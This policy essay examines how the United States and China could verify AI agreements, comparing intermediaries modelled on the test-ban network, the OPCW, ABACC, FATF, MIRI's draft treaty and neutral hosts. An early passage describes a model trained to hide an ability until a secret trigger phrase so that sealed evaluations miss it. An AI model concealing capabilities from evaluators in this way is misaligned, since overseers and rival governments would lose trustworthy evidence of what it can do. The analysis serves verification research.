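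Whistleblowers may be the best way to find a hidden site. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. A government that wanted to cheat would choose a small, loyal team. With 20 people, the chance drops to 18%, and it would drop further if AI did most of the work. An engineer who could go to prison for talking to foreign inspectors is also probably less than 1% likely to do so. Whistleblowing would probably work better in one country than in the other, which would make it hard to accept as the main safeguard.

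A sealed test can also be run honestly and still give the wrong answer. It guarantees that the right model was tested and that nobody changed the score, but not that the score reflects everything the model can do. The developer might have trained the model to hide an ability until it is given a secret phrase. If the phrase is ten random letters, there are about 140 trillion possibilities, and a million test questions would almost certainly miss it. Inspectors could look for signs of this in the training data or train the model further to bring the ability out, but both require much deeper access than asking questions, and neither is certain to work. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. This is a problem because a rival's main worry is that the other side is stronger than it looks.

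### Chips that one rival designed

The Trilateral Initiative ended before its three parties had a box they could all trust, and nearly every verification method that relies on chips has the same problem. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best AI chips, and Chinese companies design China's main alternatives. If Chinese inspectors relied on records from Nvidia chips in an American data centre, they would be trusting a company that the US government can give orders to. A chip's designer could have left a backdoor in it, and normally also controls the digital signature that software needs before the chip will accept it.

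Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design. This means removing up to about 100 layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. The chip's designer would have to disclose a closely guarded design, and experts would have to make sure the design itself contained no trap.

Inspectors could instead use their own country's chips in the sealed cluster. The developer would then have to rewrite its software to run on those chips, and would worry about what else they might do. Software could also imitate a rival's chip, but it would run roughly 10,000 times slower.

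The two sides could also run the same test on both countries' chips and compare the results. A hidden flaw in an Nvidia chip and another in a Huawei chip are unlikely to produce the same false answer, so a mismatch would be a warning. This works best for short tests, which take little computing time to repeat. Simple devices such as power meters and security cameras are easier to trust than AI chips because both sides can take them apart far more thoroughly. The United States and China could start with these devices and with visits to count chips, but they would learn much more about the size of each other's data centres than about the abilities of an unreleased model.

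## Institutional designs for an intermediary that rivals could accept

The United States and China could disagree over who owns, hosts and staffs a sealed cluster for testing an unreleased AI model. The drafters of an intermediary's charter have to decide who appoints its head, who pays for it, where it is based, which employees a government may refuse, who sees the raw data, what it publishes and what happens after a leak.

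### Seven choices

Appointing the head by consensus prevents either government from imposing its own candidate, but it also lets either one leave the post empty. The United States did roughly this to the World Trade Organization's appeals court. It began blocking new judges in 2017, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. A charter can guard against this by having a deputy take over automatically when the head's term ends.

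The power to dismiss the head matters as much. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, to remove its Brazilian director-general, José Bustani. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of bad management. Bustani said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have sent inspectors there while the Americans were preparing for war. In 2003, after he had been replaced, a tribunal for international staff ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation.

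If the two governments split the cost equally, neither can complain that the other owns the intermediary. Either could still stop paying, but a reserve would keep the intermediary running for a while. For example, if the budget is 100 a year and the founders deposit a reserve of 100 at the start, the reserve could replace one government's yearly payment of 50 for two years. That should be longer than a dispute over a single report would last.

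A right to refuse staff keeps out suspected spies, but it quickly shrinks the pool of experts. If there are 60 qualified candidates and each of two governments independently rejects 40% of them, about 22 remain (60 × 0.6 × 0.6). If only ten of the 60 know how to look for abilities that a developer has hidden, about four of those remain. Limiting each government to ten refusals would leave at least 40 candidates, but a government with something to hide could use all ten to reject those specialists.

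American critics also worry about who would staff an intermediary. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to pace AI development. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an article in the partisan American newsletter The Dossier, predicts that the signatories would end up staffing any international committee, because experts who disagreed with them would not join. The article is hostile to the whole idea, but this point deserves an answer because staff who want AI to slow down would be tempted to exaggerate what a model can do.

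The hardest choice is whether the governments should see the raw data. A government that dislikes the intermediary's verdict has nothing to check it against if neither side sees the data, but there is little reason to have an intermediary if both do.

An intermediary's charter can allow it to punish an employee who leaks, but the rival government that received the secret still has it. A penalty on the government that benefited, such as losing access to reports for a year, would deter leaks more. It would require proof of who was behind the leak, which is rarely available. A rule that stopped all exchanges after any leak would not require that proof, but a government that wanted to escape its obligations could then stage a leak.

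### The test-ban network: the same data for everyone

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 led to a worldwide network that detects shock waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and filters the air for radioactive particles. Most of the 337 planned stations and laboratories now work. They send their recordings to a data centre in Vienna, which gives both the raw recordings and its own analysis to any member state that wants them.

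The centre lists when and where an event took place, but the treaty leaves it to the members to judge whether the event was a nuclear explosion. A government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can give the same recordings to its own seismologists.

Giving every member the raw data comes close to eliminating bias, and it works because a leak would do little harm. A seismic recording from Kazakhstan reveals little except earthquakes and explosions. An AI body could share incident notices this way, as well as test results for models whose weights anyone can download. It could not give every member the raw results of tests that measure an unreleased model's bioweapons capabilities.

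Host countries run the stations on their own territory, which is the network's weak point. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa killed at least five people and released radioactivity. Within days several Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped sending data. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary. Digital signatures make the recordings hard for a host to alter, but a host can always switch a station off. Outside observers noticed the gap, though, and drew conclusions from it. An AI body that relied on power meters in data centres could state in its charter that a meter's failure to report counts as a finding in itself.

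The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Its monitoring network has operated under a preparatory commission for more than two decades, but inspectors can't visit the site of a suspected test until the treaty takes effect. If AI follows the same pattern, the two countries could begin exchanging data under a provisional arrangement long before either legislature would agree to inspections.

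### The chemical weapons body: inspectors who see part of a factory

OPCW inspectors visit commercial chemical plants that hold trade secrets. During a challenge inspection, the host can use "managed access" to limit what they see. It can cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers, and insist that inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If a site has 50 buildings and inspectors may enter ten, a state that hides forbidden work in one building has a 20% chance of being caught, rising to about 50% if it uses three.

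A host that keeps something covered must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the covered item has nothing to do with a violation. The inspectors' instruments can also run in a mode that reports only chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that the inspectors learn nothing about a company's other products. Inspectors already use this information barrier in ordinary factories.

Under managed access, an American company could cover the racks that hold its newest model while Chinese inspectors counted the others. Managed access would help less with testing the model itself. A chemist needs a room and some equipment to make nerve gas, so inspectors know which rooms to check, but a hidden ability has no separate location in a model's weights for them to inspect.

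States may reject an OPCW inspector in advance, but not once they have received notice of an inspection, which closes a loophole that the IAEA's rules leave partly open. A challenge inspection also goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused state and a few allies cannot block one. Yet no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments seem to see such a request as an accusation that would invite retaliation, much as they once saw IAEA special inspections.

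In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. The organisation was then dealing with the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught the four and expelled them. The Netherlands made the case public that October, and Russia denied attempting an attack.

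Russia was a member of the OPCW and received its official reports, but it evidently wanted more. Managed access could not have stopped the Russian officers, because it limits what inspectors collect and does nothing to protect it afterwards. The OPCW was lucky that its host could catch them in the car park, since a small country with a weak counterintelligence service might have noticed nothing. But a host with that ability is also capable of spying on the organisation itself.

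If an OPCW employee leaks confidential information, the director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission handles disputes between a member and the organisation. Under the convention, the organisation is not liable for a breach by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable formula could not claim compensation from it. An AI developer with a model worth billions of dollars would probably ask for better terms.

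### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil had competing nuclear programmes for decades, and each built an enrichment plant in secret. In 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, to inspect both programmes. Each government appoints two of the four members of its governing commission and pays half its budget. The two top staff posts alternate between Argentines and Brazilians every year. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

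ABACC has each country's inspectors check the other's facilities, rather than relying on neutral inspectors. Brazil believes a report about Argentina because the inspectors were Brazilian and had no reason to be lenient. This fits Kydd's argument that a party will believe a mediator who shares its interests. The arrangement gives each country such a mediator while treating both equally.

The drawback is that each country lets its neighbour's engineers into its most sensitive plants. Brazil limited what they could learn by putting panels around its centrifuges at Resende, so inspectors could check the uranium going in and out without seeing the machines. In 2004 the panels led to a dispute with the IAEA, which wanted a better view, and the two sides compromised.

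The IAEA inspects alongside ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, under a four-party agreement and draws its own conclusions. ABACC's commission has two members from each country, so it cannot rule against either country without the support of at least one of that country's own members. If the commission deadlocks, the IAEA can still report the problem.

An American–Chinese version of ABACC would begin from a worse position. By 1988 the presidents of Argentina and Brazil had already visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants. Neither country had a bomb, and neither seriously expected a war with the other. ABACC made an existing reconciliation more durable, and there is little evidence that it could have created one. An American–Chinese agency would also have no equivalent of the IAEA to support it.

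### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed AI charter is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. The treaty would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level Belfield treated as the threshold for extra scrutiny. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

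The treaty has an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council pays for a technical body, appoints its director-general for four years and can recall them. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general may change a technical limit alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

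To deal with bias, the draft gives the two powers equal control and doesn't ask either to trust the technical body. Each power runs its own verification, using its own intelligence services. The technical body must give both powers, unfiltered, everything it receives or produces that bears on compliance. It works more like the data centre in Vienna than an intermediary that passes on only a verdict.

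It protects against leaks partly through rules. Inspectors may read a developer's code and data on site, with a log of who looked at what, but may not take storage devices away. The ban on training more capable models probably matters more, because it makes a stolen training method worth less. The method would still be valuable to a government that planned to break the treaty.

The rules also conflict with each other. The technical body may ask for copies of a model during and after training, and it must share information about declared training runs with both powers. Read literally, these clauses could give China the weights of an American model, even though another article requires the body to protect commercial and state secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification may leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

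The same conflict weakens the Information Consolidation division, which would receive intelligence from member states. Suppose American satellites and an informant reveal a hidden data centre in China. If the United States tells the division, this draft's duty to share everything would require the division to pass the tip to China. Because the rival is certain to learn of the tip, the state in the earlier invented example of the disclosure dilemma would end up 70 worse off, the same as if it had published the evidence.

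This is the strongest objection to the design, though it applies mainly when the two powers suspect each other. Washington might well tell Beijing about a secret project in a third country, and the division could be useful for that. The draft's commentary mentions a possible remedy, the rule among intelligence services that nobody passes on a secret without the supplier's permission. The article on sharing would need an explicit exception for such material.

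Challenge inspections have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues model them on the Chemical Weapons Convention but make them stricter in some respects. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and officials can meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. But the Council must authorise each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States would each have to vote for inspections of their own data centres. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues' Council has only two members, so nobody could outvote the accused, though the accuser would at least learn something from a refusal.

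The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treats revealing their identity as a violation of the treaty. The Council can respond to a violation by calling for sanctions or making a country give up AI hardware, but both members would again need to agree.

### Red lines without a referee

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, makes proposals that need much less trust and institutional machinery. It sets out an American perspective by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

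*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents.

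Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, both governments could sign the same text but interpret it differently. The term could cover both an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who has five seconds to cancel a machine's decision. Two months later, the American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen summit differed, which shows why he was right to worry.

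The proposals involve no third party, so there is no intermediary who could be biased. They also reveal very little, because a government can promise to keep humans in charge without disclosing how good its models are. Because they reveal so little, however, they would not reassure a suspicious rival. Without examining the software, China could not tell whether an American cyber weapon waited for a human order, and it might have no clear evidence of a violation until it was attacked.

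The hotline has the same weakness as the existing lines. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, explains that Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. That is too slow for Jiang's scenario, in which two automated defence systems provoke each other faster than people can intervene.

Neither government has endorsed the proposals. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase of official talks cannot reasonably achieve even an agreement on red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. If they are right, a treaty like MIRI's is even further off. The expert proposals would at least give the governments some agreed terms to use in their direct channel.

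### A standards body that reads laws

Robert Trager of Oxford University proposed an international certifier of AI rules in 2023 and returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty at the moment and wants a body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism.

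The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, but does not inspect banks itself. It puts countries that fail on a grey or a black list. Banks elsewhere must then take extra care with customers from a blacklisted country, and many stop doing business there. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

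An international AI body would set safety standards and certify the countries whose laws met them. Governments might have to ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require companies to undergo outside safety tests, and ensure that people could stop an AI system that was developing its successor. Members would limit their AI trade with uncertified countries. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold its chipmaking machines, and South Korea its memory chips. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months.

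In May, Fortune (2026) published a similar argument by Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating FATF's standards. She concedes that the system is far from perfect. But it changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification, and it placed duties on private companies as well as governments. AI needs duties on both, since private companies build the models.

To guard against bias, Trager proposes that the body judge public documents. Anyone can read an American law and see whether it requires companies to report incidents, so the body would find it hard to distort the result. To guard against leaks, he proposes that it send no inspectors. But the body would still receive some secret information, because he also suggests that it collect data from the companies that supply computing power and make information-sharing agreements with leading developers. Google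 and Alibaba both run cloud services and train their own models, so they would be reporting partly on themselves, and the body would have to keep each company's figures from the other.

Because laws alone do not show what happens in practice, FATF's assessors visit countries and interview officials and banks. An AI body would probably need similar visits and interviews to learn what laboratories are doing. Even then, it could tell the United States very little about China's best unreleased model, a limit it would share with the certifier Trager proposed in 2023.

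The most serious objection is that the penalty might not be applied to powerful states. FATF has blacklisted countries such as Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF did not list it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not blacklisted Russia despite repeated Ukrainian requests. It decides by consensus, so a large country's allies can block a listing. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do, but they might join because they would not expect to be punished.

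### Singapore, Geneva and the Crypto AG problem

Governments could instead base their preferred intermediary in a country on neither side, such as Singapore or Switzerland. American and Chinese staff could both get visas, and neither country's police could search the office. A host agreement would normally give the body's files and employees legal immunity, including from the host's courts. Switzerland already hosts many international organisations and will hold an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

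A third country might also give an agreement political cover. Palacio (2026), a former Spanish foreign minister, argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* that nobody can present a framework for AI as a European project, an American instrument or an alliance against China. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development but can write standards that neither rival would want to propose to the other. Such standards should work best for precautions that a country would take whatever its rival did. They should work less well for reporting the abilities of an unreleased model, which a government would want to do only if its rival did too.

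PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to share testing facilities and admit only AI products that pass safety tests and independent audits. This could give those countries leverage over American and Chinese developers, but a government that bars American or Chinese products from its market is no longer a neutral host.

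Neither Singapore nor Switzerland, the obvious hosts, is entirely neutral. Singapore has hosted a US Navy logistics command since 1992, and its largest trading partner is China. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, and Moscow then said it no longer considered the country neutral.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company near Zug, provides a harder test. It sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. Many customers chose it because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company, using a law firm in Liechtenstein and shares that did not name their owner. They then had it sell many customers machines with weakened encryption, so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. The BND sold its share in 1993. The CIA continued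 the operation until 2018, and the *Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters exposed it in February 2020.

Crypto AG did have its factory in Switzerland and employed Swiss engineers, most of whom knew nothing about the operation. Iran, one of its largest customers, could have visited the building every month without discovering who owned the company. The host government did not protect the company's customers either. A later Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993 and eventually benefited from it.

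The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected its Western connections. Now that its ownership is public, Beijing would probably not trust Swiss neutrality enough to store its developers' test results in Switzerland. Washington should be just as careful about a Singaporean supplier that might have hidden Chinese owners.

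Knowing who owned Crypto AG and being able to examine its machines thoroughly, including the mathematics, would have protected its customers. An AI body in Geneva would therefore need published accounts, a list of suppliers and their owners, and equipment that experts from both countries could take apart. A neutral address is useful for meetings and legal protection if these safeguards are in place, but otherwise it may make matters worse, because people check less carefully when they trust the address.

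### Publishing the research instead

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence and to make all AI research public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly together, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Larsen and colleagues recommend this path but don't expect events to follow it.

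If everyone can read the research, governments need no trusted messenger to summarise it, and readers would soon expose a biased summary. Leaks are no longer a risk, because the plan gives up from the start the secrecy that every other design tries to protect. Larsen and colleagues think this loss is smaller than it looks, since they doubt that the winner of a race would have much of a lead anyway. Outside researchers could also look for dangerous mistakes that a secretive company had missed.

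But publishing the research would also help anyone who cheats. In the earlier example, two years of better methods let 3,600 chips do the work of 32,000. If everyone publishes those methods, a hidden site of that size could keep up with the world's research while contributing nothing. The plan therefore still depends on finding hidden chips, and it includes a separate verification scheme.

Having many companies close together is risky too. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, complete enmity and a lead of only 0.02 reduce the leader's safety to 2%. *AI 2040* avoids this result by having governments enforce limits on all companies instead of letting each choose its own level of safety. It also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which governments threaten one another's data centres, much as in nuclear deterrence. If the limits failed, publication would already have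 removed any lead large enough to let a careful developer slow down.

Some results should stay secret even under such a plan. A study that shows exactly where a model helps someone make a pathogen is useful to terrorists, who are not bound by any agreement between the states. The governments would need a confidential arrangement for those results and would have to decide who ran it.

### The designs compared

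In the table, "probably" marks an inference from how a design works rather than a term its supporters have set out. The column for a third-country host describes only what the location itself would determine.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Sisson and Jiang's red lines | Trager's standards body | Host in a third country | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The United States and China by consensus, for four years | There is no body to lead | Probably the member states together | The founders, since the address settles nothing | Publishing needs no head, but enforcing the limits probably would |
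| Who pays | The members of the Executive Council, on a scale they set | Probably each government, for its own staff | Probably the member states | The founders, though the host might offer a building | Probably each country, for its own publishing |
| Where it sits | Open, but inspectors work at the training sites | In both capitals | Probably in any member state | Singapore or Switzerland, for example | Publishing needs no headquarters |
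| Who may refuse staff | The accuser and the accused must both approve challenge inspectors | Each government chooses its own | Of little importance without inspectors | The host could refuse visas unless the agreement forbids it | Important only for inspectors who look for hidden projects |
| Who sees raw data | Both powers see everything relevant that the technical body holds | Nobody outside the government that owns it | Probably the body's staff, for data from cloud companies and developers | The charter decides | Everyone, for AI research |
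| What it publishes | Findings go to the Executive Council | Red lines and shared definitions | Its standards and the countries that meet or fail them | The charter decides | All AI research |
| What follows a leak | For a whistleblower's identity, a dispute procedure in which either power can block penalties | The plan shares little that could leak | Companies would probably stop sending data | The host's police could investigate, but staff might have immunity | Nothing for published research, though stolen weights would still matter |
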